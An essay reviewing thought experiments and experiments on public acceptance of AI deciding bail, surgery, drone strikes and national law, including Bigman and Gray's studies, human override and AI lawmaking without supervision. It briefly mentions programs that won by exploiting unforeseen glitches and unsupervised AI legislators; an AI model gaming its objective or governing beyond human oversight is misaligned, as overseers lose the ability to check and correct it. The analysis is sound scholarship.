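# Thought experiments on handing government, medicine and war to AI

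## What these thought experiments ask and how answers are measured

A handover scenario is an imagined case in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes over a decision that people now make. The decision might be whether a defendant is released before trial, which treatment a patient receives, what a country's laws should be or whom an army attacks. Philosophers use these cases to ask what, if anything, would be wrong with the handover. Psychologists and pollsters present them to the public to learn how many people would accept it and under what conditions.

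Seán OHeigeartaigh described a simple version in *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a 2013 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. At a workshop on autonomy in military robotics, a speaker asked the audience whether they would let another person make a moral decision for them and, if not, why not. The speaker then asked the same two questions about a machine.

OHeigeartaigh's own answer about people was yes. He didn't have time to reach a sound view on his diet, the environment, fair trade and every other moral issue, so he relied on better-informed people who roughly shared his outlook, and he occasionally examined their reasoning to check that he agreed. He was surprised to find this habit unusual. He was much more cautious about relying on a machine, even one that outperformed people almost every time. Blay Whitby had earlier asked, in *Computing Machinery and Morality*,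 under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a machine's moral judgement. That question is harder to avoid when it is asked about a person as well as a machine, because "I should make my own moral decisions" is an objection to delegation in general and gives no reason to treat the machine differently.

### What a scenario has to specify

The terms "a machine" and "a moral decision" leave nearly every detail unspecified. A usable scenario has to state what the machine decides, whom it replaces, how well it performs, whether anyone can intervene, and who bears the consequences. Changing any of these details changes the question that respondents are answering.

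Answers depend partly on which decision is handed over. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 Americans, of whom some 3,000 chose between a human and an algorithm. Respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often when the decision was which defendants to release before trial, and 4.3 points more often when it was whether to approve bank loans. The breadth of the decision matters too. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out that an employer who tells someone to go and solve a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody". A flexible machine would need all those unspoken limits too.

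Who the machine replaces can matter even more. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' scores on a maths test. Participants could get help from a statistical model or another participant, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The American result appears to point the other way, but the human alternative in Bansak and Paulson's study was a judge or a bank manager rather than a stranger guessing at test scores. Sele and Chugunova also avoided making participants choose between the model and their own judgement, because people tend to give any advice less weight than their own opinion.

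For *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in the UK about AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. Human involvement raised acceptance, but accuracy and cost mattered more to the 2,143 respondents, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*.

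"Who bears the result" covers both who suffers from a mistake and who answers for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence on who suffers. Its participants refused to let any AI advisor act for them in 37% of choices about personal messages, such as an apology, and in 40% of choices that affected other people, such as screening job candidates. The two rates are close, but nobody in these tasks stood to lose their liberty or their life. On who answers for mistakes, the philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible. Bryson (2020) sees less uncertainty in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people design every AI system and can document their choices, so responsibility stays with them. A scenario that gives the machine no maker or owner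 pushes the reader towards Lin's worry.

### Thought experiments, vignettes and polls

In a philosopher's thought experiment, one imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives the example of Judith Thomson's violinist. You wake to find that music lovers have connected you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. Most readers feel that staying would be generous but that you may leave. If you may leave, a right to life differs from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, and an argument against abortion that treats the two as the same fails. The argument doesn't depend on a survey of how many readers agree.

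Handover scenarios can test claims in the same way. Suppose someone claims that the only thing wrong with machine judges is their mistakes. A scenario can then describe a machine whose mistakes are no more frequent or serious than those of human judges. A person who now drops the complaint had a performance objection, which goes away if the machine does well enough. A person who still objects has a principled objection, which no improvement in results would remove, so the claim is false of that person.

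Small details in a thought experiment can change the verdict people reach. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, and who seems to learn something new from her first red tomato. In Daniel Dennett's version, Mary gets a blue banana instead and spots the trick at once, because knowing everything physical about colour includes knowing how a yellow banana would look to her. The two stories start from the same premise and support opposite conclusions. Bryson criticises much of AI ethics for using AI as an "intuition pump" for thinking about human nature and paying too little attention to what real systems can compute.

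Psychologists use this sensitivity to detail in vignette experiments, where people read short stories that differ in one or more details. Researchers randomly assign who reads which version, so they can treat a difference in the answers as the effect of the detail, plus some noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray used this method to ask about driving, courts, medicine and war. Such a study can show that a detail changes people's opinions and by how much, but not whether those opinions are correct.

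An opinion poll usually asks everyone the same question. With a good sample, it gives the share of a population who say yes to that wording. Different wording might change the result, though researchers on autonomous weapons still disagree about this. Direct questions can also mislead about priorities. When Bansak and Paulson asked respondents what mattered most in a bail decision-maker, 26% said fairness between racial groups and 20% said not jailing people by mistake. But fairness counted least in the same respondents' actual choices. They valued closing a 20-point racial gap in mistaken jailings about as much as cutting the rate of mistaken jailings by three points for both groups. This may be partly because respondents had to work out the gap themselves from two figures on the screen, although those who took longer over the survey gave fairness no more weight.

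### One version each, or all of them

Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one version or several. Sele and Chugunova showed each participant only one (a between-subjects design). One group of 108 people handed over the prediction completely, while another group of 184 could adjust what they received. Neither group knew what the other was doing, so participants could not tailor their answers to the comparison.

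Park and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which the same 121 people considered an AI advisor in several roles. This takes fewer participants than assigning a separate group to each role. Participants turned down every advisor in 12% of choices when the role was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message for review, and 38% when it was to act on their behalf. The comparison between advising and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, while drafting used different ones.

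In a within-subjects design, one answer can influence the next. Florian Stoeckel's team asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought discrimination was in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters, and varied the order at random. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered AI first became more worried about human recruiters, and people who considered humans first became less worried about AI. The workshop speaker's pair of questions is also a within-subjects comparison, but in a fixed order, with the person first and the machine second. If moral decisions resemble hiring in this respect, that order led people to judge the machine more favourably.

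### Holding performance equal

Many people would reject a machine simply because they expect it to do the job badly. Researchers therefore stipulate outcome parity, meaning that the machine does exactly as well as the people it would replace. Without this stipulation, researchers could not distinguish algorithm aversion, a preference for the human over a machine that performs at least as well, from a sensible preference for whoever is more competent.

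In practice, studies approximate equal performance by humans and AI. Sele and Chugunova told participants that the model and the other person were each off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Bansak and Paulson varied the performance figures at random over the same range for humans and algorithms, so that neither performed better overall. This also let them estimate a switching point, the smallest improvement over human results at which people accept the machine. On average, people favored the bail algorithm as much as an otherwise identical human once the crime rate under the algorithm was 8 percentage points lower, but no improvement in fairness alone was enough to close the gap.

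Telling readers that a machine and a human perform equally well does not control what else they assume about the two. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed that changing one detail of a story also changes what people believe about details it leaves out. For example, readers told that a country is "a democracy" are more likely to think it is in Europe. Specifying background details prevented such shifts for those details and closely related ones, but beliefs about other details could still change. Similarly, someone told that a machine judge makes as many errors as a human may still assume that it cannot explain its decisions, or that its errors are stranger.

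Bansak and Paulson's data fit this worry. Respondents who believed that human judges are both fairer and more effective in the real world chose the human 63% of the time, while those who believed this of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time, though the figures they were shown favoured neither. They may not have fully believed the figures, or they may have liked one side to begin with and formed their beliefs to match. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so respondents' average preference for humans does not prove that they had a principled objection.

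### Rare failures

Average accuracy is only part of performance, and OHeigeartaigh's caution about machines depends on the other parts. He supposed that the people he trusts decide as well as he would in ideal circumstances, or better, nine times out of ten. He then imagined a machine that matches or beats a human 99.99% of the time. The two figures use slightly different standards, but they are easy to compare if we treat both as rates of getting things right.

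In 10,000 decisions, the trusted people fail 1,000 times and the machine fails once. If *h* is the average harm from a human failure and *m* is the average harm from a machine failure, the expected loss per decision is 0.1 × *h* for the people and 0.0001 × *m* for the machine. The machine has the higher expected loss only if *m* is more than 1,000 times *h*. If the average human failure costs $1,000, the machine's single failure would have to cost more than $1 million.

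A few disasters can cancel out that margin. Suppose that 99 of every 100 machine failures are no worse than a person's, and the remaining one is 100,000 times as bad. The average machine failure is then just over 1,000 times as bad, and the machine does more harm overall. Such a disaster happens only once in a million decisions on average, and a trial of 1,000 decisions would have about a nine in ten chance of showing no failure of any kind.

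OHeigeartaigh expects such failures from machines rather than people because human error has bounds. We know many of our biases and can partly correct for them, and there is a limit to how insane a balanced, intelligent person's wrong answer will be. Machines can go wrong in ways that no one would think to guard against. He cites two simple pricing programs that bid against each other until a book about flies cost $23 million, and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Learning systems are even harder to follow. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a US championship in a space-combat game with fleets that no human player would have designed, and another program got through Super Mario by exploiting unknown glitches. Both programs succeeded, but the more alien a winning strategy looks, the less you can learn from spot-checking its reasoning and the more you have to rely on results alone.

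One commenter doubted that human error has bounds, since only a lack of means stops a person bent on destruction, and added that a program can at least be debugged. Another asked who decides what counts as a "better" allocation of public money, since a figure like 99.99% means little until that is settled. The first objection has some force, since the people OHeigeartaigh trusts are safe partly because they are balanced, but also because they only advise him and he can ignore them.

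### Advice, override and autonomy

Three terms describe the range from advising to deciding. In an advisory role, the machine recommends and a person decides. Under human override, the machine decides and a person can reverse the decision. Under full autonomy, nobody reviews individual decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale of five levels, defined by what remains for the user to do. At the fourth, the user is an "approver" whom the system consults when it fails or meets a high-risk step. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

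The EU's AI Act combines these arrangements. The European Commission's *Article 14* says the overseer of a "high-risk" system should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to halt it with a stop button. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

People like having a human overseer to guard against rare failures, but the overseer can miss them. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the share choosing the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust its output. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to correct the recommendations that were furthest off. An overseer would probably notice a $23 million price on a book about flies, but participants missed badly wrong test scores because they looked like any other test scores. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative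 at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is one where people hear that a system works 99% of the time and stop paying attention.

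## The same question asked about driving, courts, medicine and war

A study of only one field cannot show whether people object to machines in that field or to machines deciding anyone's fate. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked nearly the same question about driving, courts, medicine and war. They ran nine studies with people in the United States and Canada, most of whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 20 or 30 cents.

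In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine making decisions and then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were, in effect, that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that the law or some other authority should forbid it from making them. Bigman and Gray reverse the score on the third statement and call the average of the three "permissibility". By "aversion" they mean only that the machine scores lower than an adult human, so participants can be averse to the machine even if they also rate the human low.

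### A child's surgery and a drone strike

In the medical story, a car has hit a child named Jason. He is stable but will probably never walk again. A new operation could repair his spinal cord, but it has "a 5% chance of killing the patient". Time is short and nobody can reach his parents. In one version, Dr. Jones, who has a great capacity for both reason and compassion, decides whether to operate. In the other, the decision is made by HealthComp, a computer system that reasons just as well but is "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Both choose to operate, and Jason dies in both versions.

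In the military story, a US drone over Baghdad detects a man who matches the description of a known terrorist and is hiding in a crowded suburb. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system, CompNet, decides to fire a missile "despite the possibility of collateral damage". The terrorist survives, and the missile kills four children on their way to school.

The other two stories were less detailed. In one, a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and in the other, a state committee or CompNet would decide which prisoners to release on parole. The table gives mean permissibility in the first six studies.

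| Study | People recruited | Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | Driving | None given | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 241 | Parole | None given | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 240 | Surgery | Child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 242 | Drone strike | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| 4, repeated | 243 | Drone strike | Four children die | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 485 | Drone strike | Good or bad, averaged | 1.90 | 3.53 |
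| 6 | 239 | Surgery | Child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The machine scored lower every time. The gap was smallest for the successful operation (0.62 standard deviations) and largest for parole (1.61). The repeat of Study 4 left out the lines about compassion, and the result hardly changed. Participants assumed on their own that CompNet lacked feeling, rating its capacity to feel at 1.08 out of 5.

Studies 5 and 6 tested whether people were only blaming the machine for a disaster. In half of the stories in Study 5, the missile kills the terrorist and slightly injures a few bystanders. Good outcomes raised permissibility ratings by about 0.7 points overall, but the gap between colonel and computer did not change reliably. In Study 6, Jason recovers fully, but HealthComp still scored 2.71. That is about the same as Dr. Jones scored in Study 3, where the doctor's decision killed Jason, though the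 two studies described the decision-makers slightly differently.

Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion does not come from expecting machines to decide badly, and they treat it as something close to a principled objection. But one good outcome is little evidence of how often a machine would be right, and the three statements were about "these decisions" in general. A participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still expect HealthComp to kill the next child. The studies also included no decision without moral weight, so they cannot show whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions.

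### What the mediation analysis can establish

Bigman and Gray explain the aversion by mind perception, the extent to which people see something as able to think (agency) and feel (experience). In the parole study, participants rated the committee members 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience. They rated CompNet 2.73 and 1.20, so the gap in experience was more than twice the gap in agency.

To connect these ratings with permissibility, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third variable and a part that doesn't. It first estimates how far replacing the human with a machine lowers the mind ratings. It then estimates how closely mind ratings go with permissibility among people who read about the same decision-maker. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, and whatever is left over is the direct effect.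 For parole the sum is:

−0.80 (total) = −0.39 (through agency) − 0.09 (through experience) − 0.32 (direct)

Each number is half of the corresponding gap in points because of how the researchers coded the two groups. Perceived mind therefore statistically accounts for 60% of the gap, nearly all of it through thinking. In Study 4 the share was 83%, mostly through feeling, and in Study 6 only the path through thinking was reliable. The explanation that people want a decision-maker who can both think and feel would be more convincing if the balance between thinking and feeling shifted less across studies.

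The first step of the analysis is causal. The researchers chose at random who read about a machine, so reading about one did lower the mind ratings. The second step is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to believe that HealthComp has feelings. People who had already rejected the machine may have rated its mind lower to match, and in Studies 3 to 6 they rated permissibility first and mind second. Study 5 gives some reason to suspect this. Participants credited the decision-maker with more mind when the strike went well (2.89) than when it went badly (2.56), although the outcome of a strike does not change the decision-maker's capacity to think or feel.

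People's judgments may also depend not on perceived mind itself but on something that goes along with it and that the researchers did not measure, such as whether the decision-maker can explain itself or answer for a mistake. In addition, almost everyone in Study 5 gave CompNet the lowest possible score for feeling, so the estimated link between feeling and permissibility comes almost entirely from people who rated the colonel.

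Bigman and Gray got better evidence by changing perceived mind directly, in an experiment about a human. They described Colonel Jones to 485 people as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised permissibility from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind affects who people think may order a strike, at least among humans. But a colonel who thinks poorly will presumably also choose targets poorly, so part of the effect may be an ordinary objection to poor performance.

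### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

Study 7 included an option for the machine to advise the doctor. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 4 chose HealthComp. In total, 96 wanted the doctor to make the final decision. Compared with an even three-way split, the effect size (Cohen's *w*) is about 0.74, where 0.5 counts as large.

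Study 8 tried to make the machine seem to have feelings. Participants heard a recording in which HealthComp either used a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or used an expressive voice and said it had them. Permissibility was 2.29 with the flat voice and 2.43 with the expressive one, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that apparent feelings made the machine more acceptable but also unsettling (the "uncanny valley"), and that the two effects cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that few people believed the recording, since the expressive HealthComp still scored only 1.95 out of 5 for experience.

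In Study 9, the researchers made the machine more expert, and the result depended on how they asked the question. In one version, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% did, a large effect (φ = 0.67). Kramer and colleagues found something similar that year in a study with eighteen scenarios.

In the other version, each of 482 people read about only one decision-maker, with a success rate of 75% or 95%, and learned that doctors average 75%. HealthComp scored 2.49 overall and Dr. Jones 2.94, and the higher success rate made no reliable difference to either. Whether the decision-maker was human explains only about 3% of the variation here. (The paper reports a partial η² of 0.34, but its test statistic implies 0.034.) Dr. Jones with a 75% success rate scored slightly higher than HealthComp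 with 95%, at 2.94 against 2.63, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The choice version comes closest to outcome parity. With equal records, 93% preferred the doctor, which looks like strong algorithm aversion. But a 20-point improvement was evidently more than enough to change most people's choice, so their objection was not principled. The 28% who still chose the doctor may have had a principled objection, needed a bigger improvement, or not quite believed the figures. People who rate one decision-maker in isolation never have to say how many more failed operations they would accept to get the one they prefer.

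### Has the aversion lasted?

These participants answered before anyone could discuss a moral problem with a fluent chatbot. Exposure to such chatbots doesn't seem to have changed the perception that machines lack feeling. In a 2026 study by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, described in PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, participants rated AI decision-making at 8.35 on a 9-point scale from "feeling" to "reason", and a typical human's at 4.33.

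The closest recent replication is about driving. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) adapted the three permissibility statements for two experiments with 523 people in China. Participants read that the AI drove as well as an experienced human. In the second experiment, a car is about to hit two pedestrians, and swerving would send it over a cliff and kill its driver. Before participants learned what happened, the AI scored 2.27 for permissibility and the human 4.00, a slightly wider gap than the one found in America in 2018. More than half of the participants reported some experience with fully self-driving vehicles, so familiarity had not removed the aversion.

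Once participants knew the outcome, the gap halved, with the AI rated 2.65 and the human driver 3.50. Most of the change came from cases in which the car kept going and killed the pedestrians. The rating for a human driver who saved himself this way fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the rating for an AI that saved its driver rose from 2.24 to 2.77. People seem to have trusted the human driver in advance, then trusted him less because of his choice.

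Results in medicine are more mixed. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, a man has been in a coma for years with almost no chance of waking, and a human or robot doctor decides whether to turn off his life support. People approved less of the robot's decision to turn it off than of the human's, but they did not approve less of the robot's decision to keep it on. The difference also disappeared when the patient was conscious and had asked for life support to be withdrawn.

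Laakasuo and colleagues see a problem here for the mind-perception account. If people object because the robot lacks a mind, they should disapprove of everything it decides, including keeping the patient alive. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Bigman and Gray asked who may decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether the decision was right. Someone can believe that a robot should not make the decision and still agree that it chose correctly. Still, perceived mind cannot explain why people penalise the robot for one choice and not for the other.

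Doubt about the robot's competence is a better explanation. If its prognosis might be wrong, keeping the patient alive is safer. When Laakasuo and colleagues described both doctors as highly competent, people approved about equally of their decisions to turn off life support. Oddly, people then approved less of the robot's decision to keep it on, by about half a point on the 7-point scale.

The same experiments suggest that limiting AI to an advisory role may not help, since the penalty for turning off life support appeared whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. When Study 7 asked people to pick an arrangement in advance, most favoured a doctor advised by AI, but they may like this less once the advice is to let someone die. People are also wary of moral advice from AI more generally, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which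 summarises four studies by Myers and Everett (2025) with 2,604 participants. They most distrusted utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total benefit even at some individual's expense.

The main contrary result concerns a more modest job, checking that rules are followed. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) described a shoe company that appoints either an executive or an AI to check that its factories follow ethical rules. People were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). In a later study, 302 Americans used a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI) to indicate which would produce more ethical results. The average was 46.9 for enforcing agreed labour rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. The enforcement average is close to the midpoint, so the direct question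 showed less resistance to AI enforcing rules than setting them, but no general preference for AI. The executive in the shoe study also worked for a company that rewarded profit, which probably made the human option less appealing.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes a narrower exception. Participants saw a human and an AI disagree about a "justified defection", roughly a refusal to cooperate with someone who deserves to be refused. They preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad.

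The aversion to machines making life-and-death decisions has persisted in other countries and when people consider newer machines. It is weaker when the machine takes the cautious option or applies rules that people have already decided on, two conditions the 2018 studies did not test.

### Machines with minds and institutions without them

If people object to machines because they lack minds, they should accept a machine that they believe has one. Study 8 tested this only weakly, because the expressive recording raised HealthComp's score for feeling but still left it low. Experiments on human-like machines have mixed results, and they are also a weak test because a human-like appearance is a poor substitute for a mind. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like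 features, and another by Malle and colleagues in which people judged human-like robots more the way they judge humans. But Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found an uncanny humanoid robot's decisions less moral than a human's.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people attribute a mind to the AI and give moral consideration to AI in general, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. The researchers did not ask whether the AI should make decisions for anyone. If HealthComp were sentient, the objection that it cannot feel might no longer apply, but people would then have to ask whether it had interests of its own and what they owed it.

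That last worry matters because machines appeal to people partly because they have no interests of their own. In one of the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than the human (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7), and a mediation analysis linked this to their better opinion of it. In the next study, the researchers told half of the participants that the AI or human had previously put profit before ethics. If lower suspicion explained the AI's advantage, this should have shrunk it, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the AI less than the human, so the test doesn't refute the explanation, but an experiment has again failed to confirm a mediation result.

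The mind-perception account also has trouble explaining why people accept decisions from institutions. Parole committees, courts and ministries feel no fear or compassion, yet people let them decide who goes free. Study 2 avoided this problem because its questions were about what "the committee members", rather than the committee itself, could think and feel. A defender of the account can fairly reply that an institution's decisions are made by members who do have minds.

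But suppose the committee members must add up points from a fixed table and release every prisoner who scores below a certain number, so their compassion can't affect the decision. Suppose also that CompNet would apply the same table. People who accept the committee but reject CompNet cannot be asking for feelings to guide the decision. They may instead want a person to appeal to or to blame. People who reject both probably want a decision-maker with discretion, which fits the mind-perception account well.

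Bigman and Gray did not make this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that support for AI rose 12 points when the rules were already fixed, and from a British survey on visas and parking permits by Horvath and colleagues, in which accuracy and cost mattered more than human involvement. Neither study offered people a committee without discretion, which would be needed to tell whether people want a mind or specifically a human.

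## An AI that makes national law

A legislature makes the rules for everybody, including parole boards and surgeons, and in a democracy voters can remove its members. Handing lawmaking to an AI therefore raises a worry that hardly came up with HealthComp or CompNet, which is that people might lose something even if the AI governed them very well.

The scenario is strongest when the AI outperforms parliament by the citizens' own standards. Suppose that every citizen writes down in advance what the law ought to achieve, and ten years later nearly all of them agree that the AI's laws have achieved more of it than parliament's did. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?* (in Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the *Hungarian Philosophical Review*), the philosopher Zsolt Kapelner imagines a cluster of algorithms that gradually takes over legislation, government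 and perhaps the courts, with no human supervision, while a constitution still protects basic rights. The algorithms don't form a single mind with desires of its own, so there is no robot dictator. Their makers cannot control or precisely predict what they decide, so the software engineers are not secretly in charge either.

"Better by the citizens' own standards" is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose parliament's climate law cuts emissions by 30% and eliminates 20,000 jobs. If the AI's law makes the same cut but eliminates only 10,000 jobs, anyone who cares about emissions or jobs should prefer it. If it cuts emissions by 50% and eliminates 30,000 jobs, some citizens will call it better and others worse, and no amount of computing power will show that either group is mistaken. Kapelner replies to such doubts that some political choices, such as Nazi Germany's, are worse than others.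 That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how many jobs a cut in emissions is worth.

Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, notes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that few people have argued outright for a total handover to AI, although most Europeans in a 2021 poll wanted AI to replace at least some politicians. The thought experiment is useful mainly for finding out what people want from a legislature besides good laws.

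### From a road junction to terrorism

In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, the law professor Lawrence Solum (2019) works up to national policy in small steps, so readers can more easily see where they stop agreeing. He begins with DissoMaster, an old program that calculates financial awards in divorces. A legislature could pass a statute that makes its output binding. Few people would object, because the statute would only be shorthand for enacting the program's formula.

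The next thought experiment is set at an imaginary junction in a future Shanghai, where ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and 23 walkways meet. Drivers find a way around every rule the traffic engineers invent. Every driver would be better off if all obeyed, but none trusts the others to, and the jams cost 1.6 trillion yuan a year. The city therefore builds SAITA, the Shanghai Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority. SAITA writes the traffic code, announces it on electronic signs and enforces it with cameras, fines, jail terms and cranes that lift offending cars off the road. It varies the rules at random to learn what works. When it detects a new kind of harmful driving, it can invent a word for the offence and add it to the code. Traffic gets worse for several days, but within two years it flows smoothly, and people start asking for SAITA to regulate other things.

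Solum calls a system like this "artificially intelligent law" if it can generate legal rules, apply them, and use deep learning to revise them in response to their effects. He then imagines systems with the same abilities in other areas. One regulates greenhouse gases by weighing costs and benefits, and some firms and workers lose out. Another writes prison rules that reduce violence but also the number of guards. A third fights terrorism through pervasive surveillance and detains people who are still planning an attack.

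Solum expects people to object when the AI moves on to national law. He chose traffic because cameras already issue fines that hardly anyone contests, and because obscure technocrats already write the traffic rules. With climate, prisons and terrorism, he predicts, "civil society groups would howl". He has no survey to support this, and some readers will have already objected to SAITA, because it experiments on drivers without asking them and can jail people for an offence it made up itself. Bigman and Gray's participants objected even to a computer that decided parole but wrote no laws.

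Several things change between traffic and terrorism, so an objection at the last step is hard to interpret. Shorter waits are good for nearly everyone who uses a junction, but climate rules have winners and losers. SAITA jails drivers for what they have already done, while the terrorism system can also detain people for what they are planning. Someone who objects only to the terrorism system may be objecting to mass surveillance or to detention before any attack, and neither would be better if humans did it. A cleaner test would compare a climate AI that has to meet parliament's target with one that sets its own. Solum doesn't offer this comparison, because in all his examples someone else has given the system its task. His examples still have a legislature that could presumably take the task back, while Kapelner's scenario does not.

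### Why accept it?

Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent government. Laws can take away people's property or liberty, and doing so through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith is presumptively unjust. A society should therefore replace an incompetent decision method with a competent one. Brennan uses this argument to defend epistocracy, or rule by people with political knowledge. As Kapelner points out, the argument depends only on the quality of decisions, so it also implies that an AI should replace the experts if it decides better than any panel of them.

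A patient has a right to a competent surgeon, but not to the best surgeon in the country. Similarly, Brennan's principle doesn't require replacing a parliament that is competent but worse than the AI. The argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that it is wrong to keep imposing harms that a better method would avoid. This premise is plausible if parliament's mistakes kill thousands of people a year, but much less so if they slightly reduce economic growth.

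Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, defends a more general principle in *Chief Justice Robots*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy that introduces his article on AI judges. He argues that people should evaluate the result and not the process. If a computer diagnoses diseases reliably, he thinks we should use it whether or not we would call it intelligent, and he applies the same reasoning to writing judicial opinions. His test compares the program with, say, ten average performers on ten tasks. Expert evaluators mark the work without knowing who did it, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't need to beat the best performers, because it wouldn't be replacing them. For judges, Volokh measures quality by whether the opinion persuades the evaluators.

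He would introduce such judges gradually. An AI would first draft opinions for a human judge. If judges consistently find its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, they should eventually let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. AI judges would ultimately develop the law as well as apply it. In 1992, Solum described a similar progression in the management of trusts. A program first helps the human trustee, later the trustee has to follow its investment advice, and finally a client asks why anyone is still paying the trustee.

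Volokh's principle works less well for a parliament. Experienced lawyers can often agree that an opinion is sound even if they dislike the outcome. Evaluators of a tax law would disagree because they want different things, so the choice of panel would largely determine the law. Putting every citizen on the panel would avoid this problem, but the test would then amount to a referendum.

Persuasiveness is also a worse guide to laws than to judicial opinions, since a law can persuade everyone who reads it and still fail in practice. Ten tasks also reveal little about rare failures, because a system that produces one disastrous text in every 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting through ten without one. Volokh does treat hacking and unexpected glitches as the main practical concern. They matter even more in a legislature, because a bad law binds the whole country and can't be corrected by a higher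 court the way a bad judgment can.

Volokh also makes an exception to his own principle when he says that AI judges would have to explain their decisions to be credible. He can count the explanation as part of the result, but people mostly want it so they can learn about the process.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

Some objections to AI lawmakers concern how well the AI performs, so they no longer apply once the scenario stipulates that its laws are better. Solum discusses two: that a machine would add up costs and benefits and ignore what people deserve, and that it would apply rules too rigidly to unusual cases. People also make both objections to human regulators, and neither counts against the machine if it handles these matters as well as the regulators do.

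John Danaher's objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) would apply even if an AI made better laws. An algocracy is a political system run by algorithms, and often even the people who built it can't understand its decisions. Danaher starts from the view, shared by many liberal philosophers, that political power is legitimate only if its use rests on reasons every reasonable citizen could accept. As Kapelner summarises the argument, citizens who can't find out the reasons for a decision can always reasonably suspect that they would have rejected them. The decision then has no authority over them, even if the hidden reasons are excellent.

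Whether this objection also applies to courts, central banks and expert agencies depends on who must be able to follow the reasons. If every citizen must be able to follow them in practice, central banks are illegitimate too, because hardly any citizen can check the economic models they use to set interest rates. But other economists can check those models and criticize them publicly. Courts publish their reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. Expert agencies typically have to justify their rules, and in many countries people can challenge those rules in court. If the objection requires only that someone outside the institution can understand and contest a decision, it still rules out an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow, but not these institutions.

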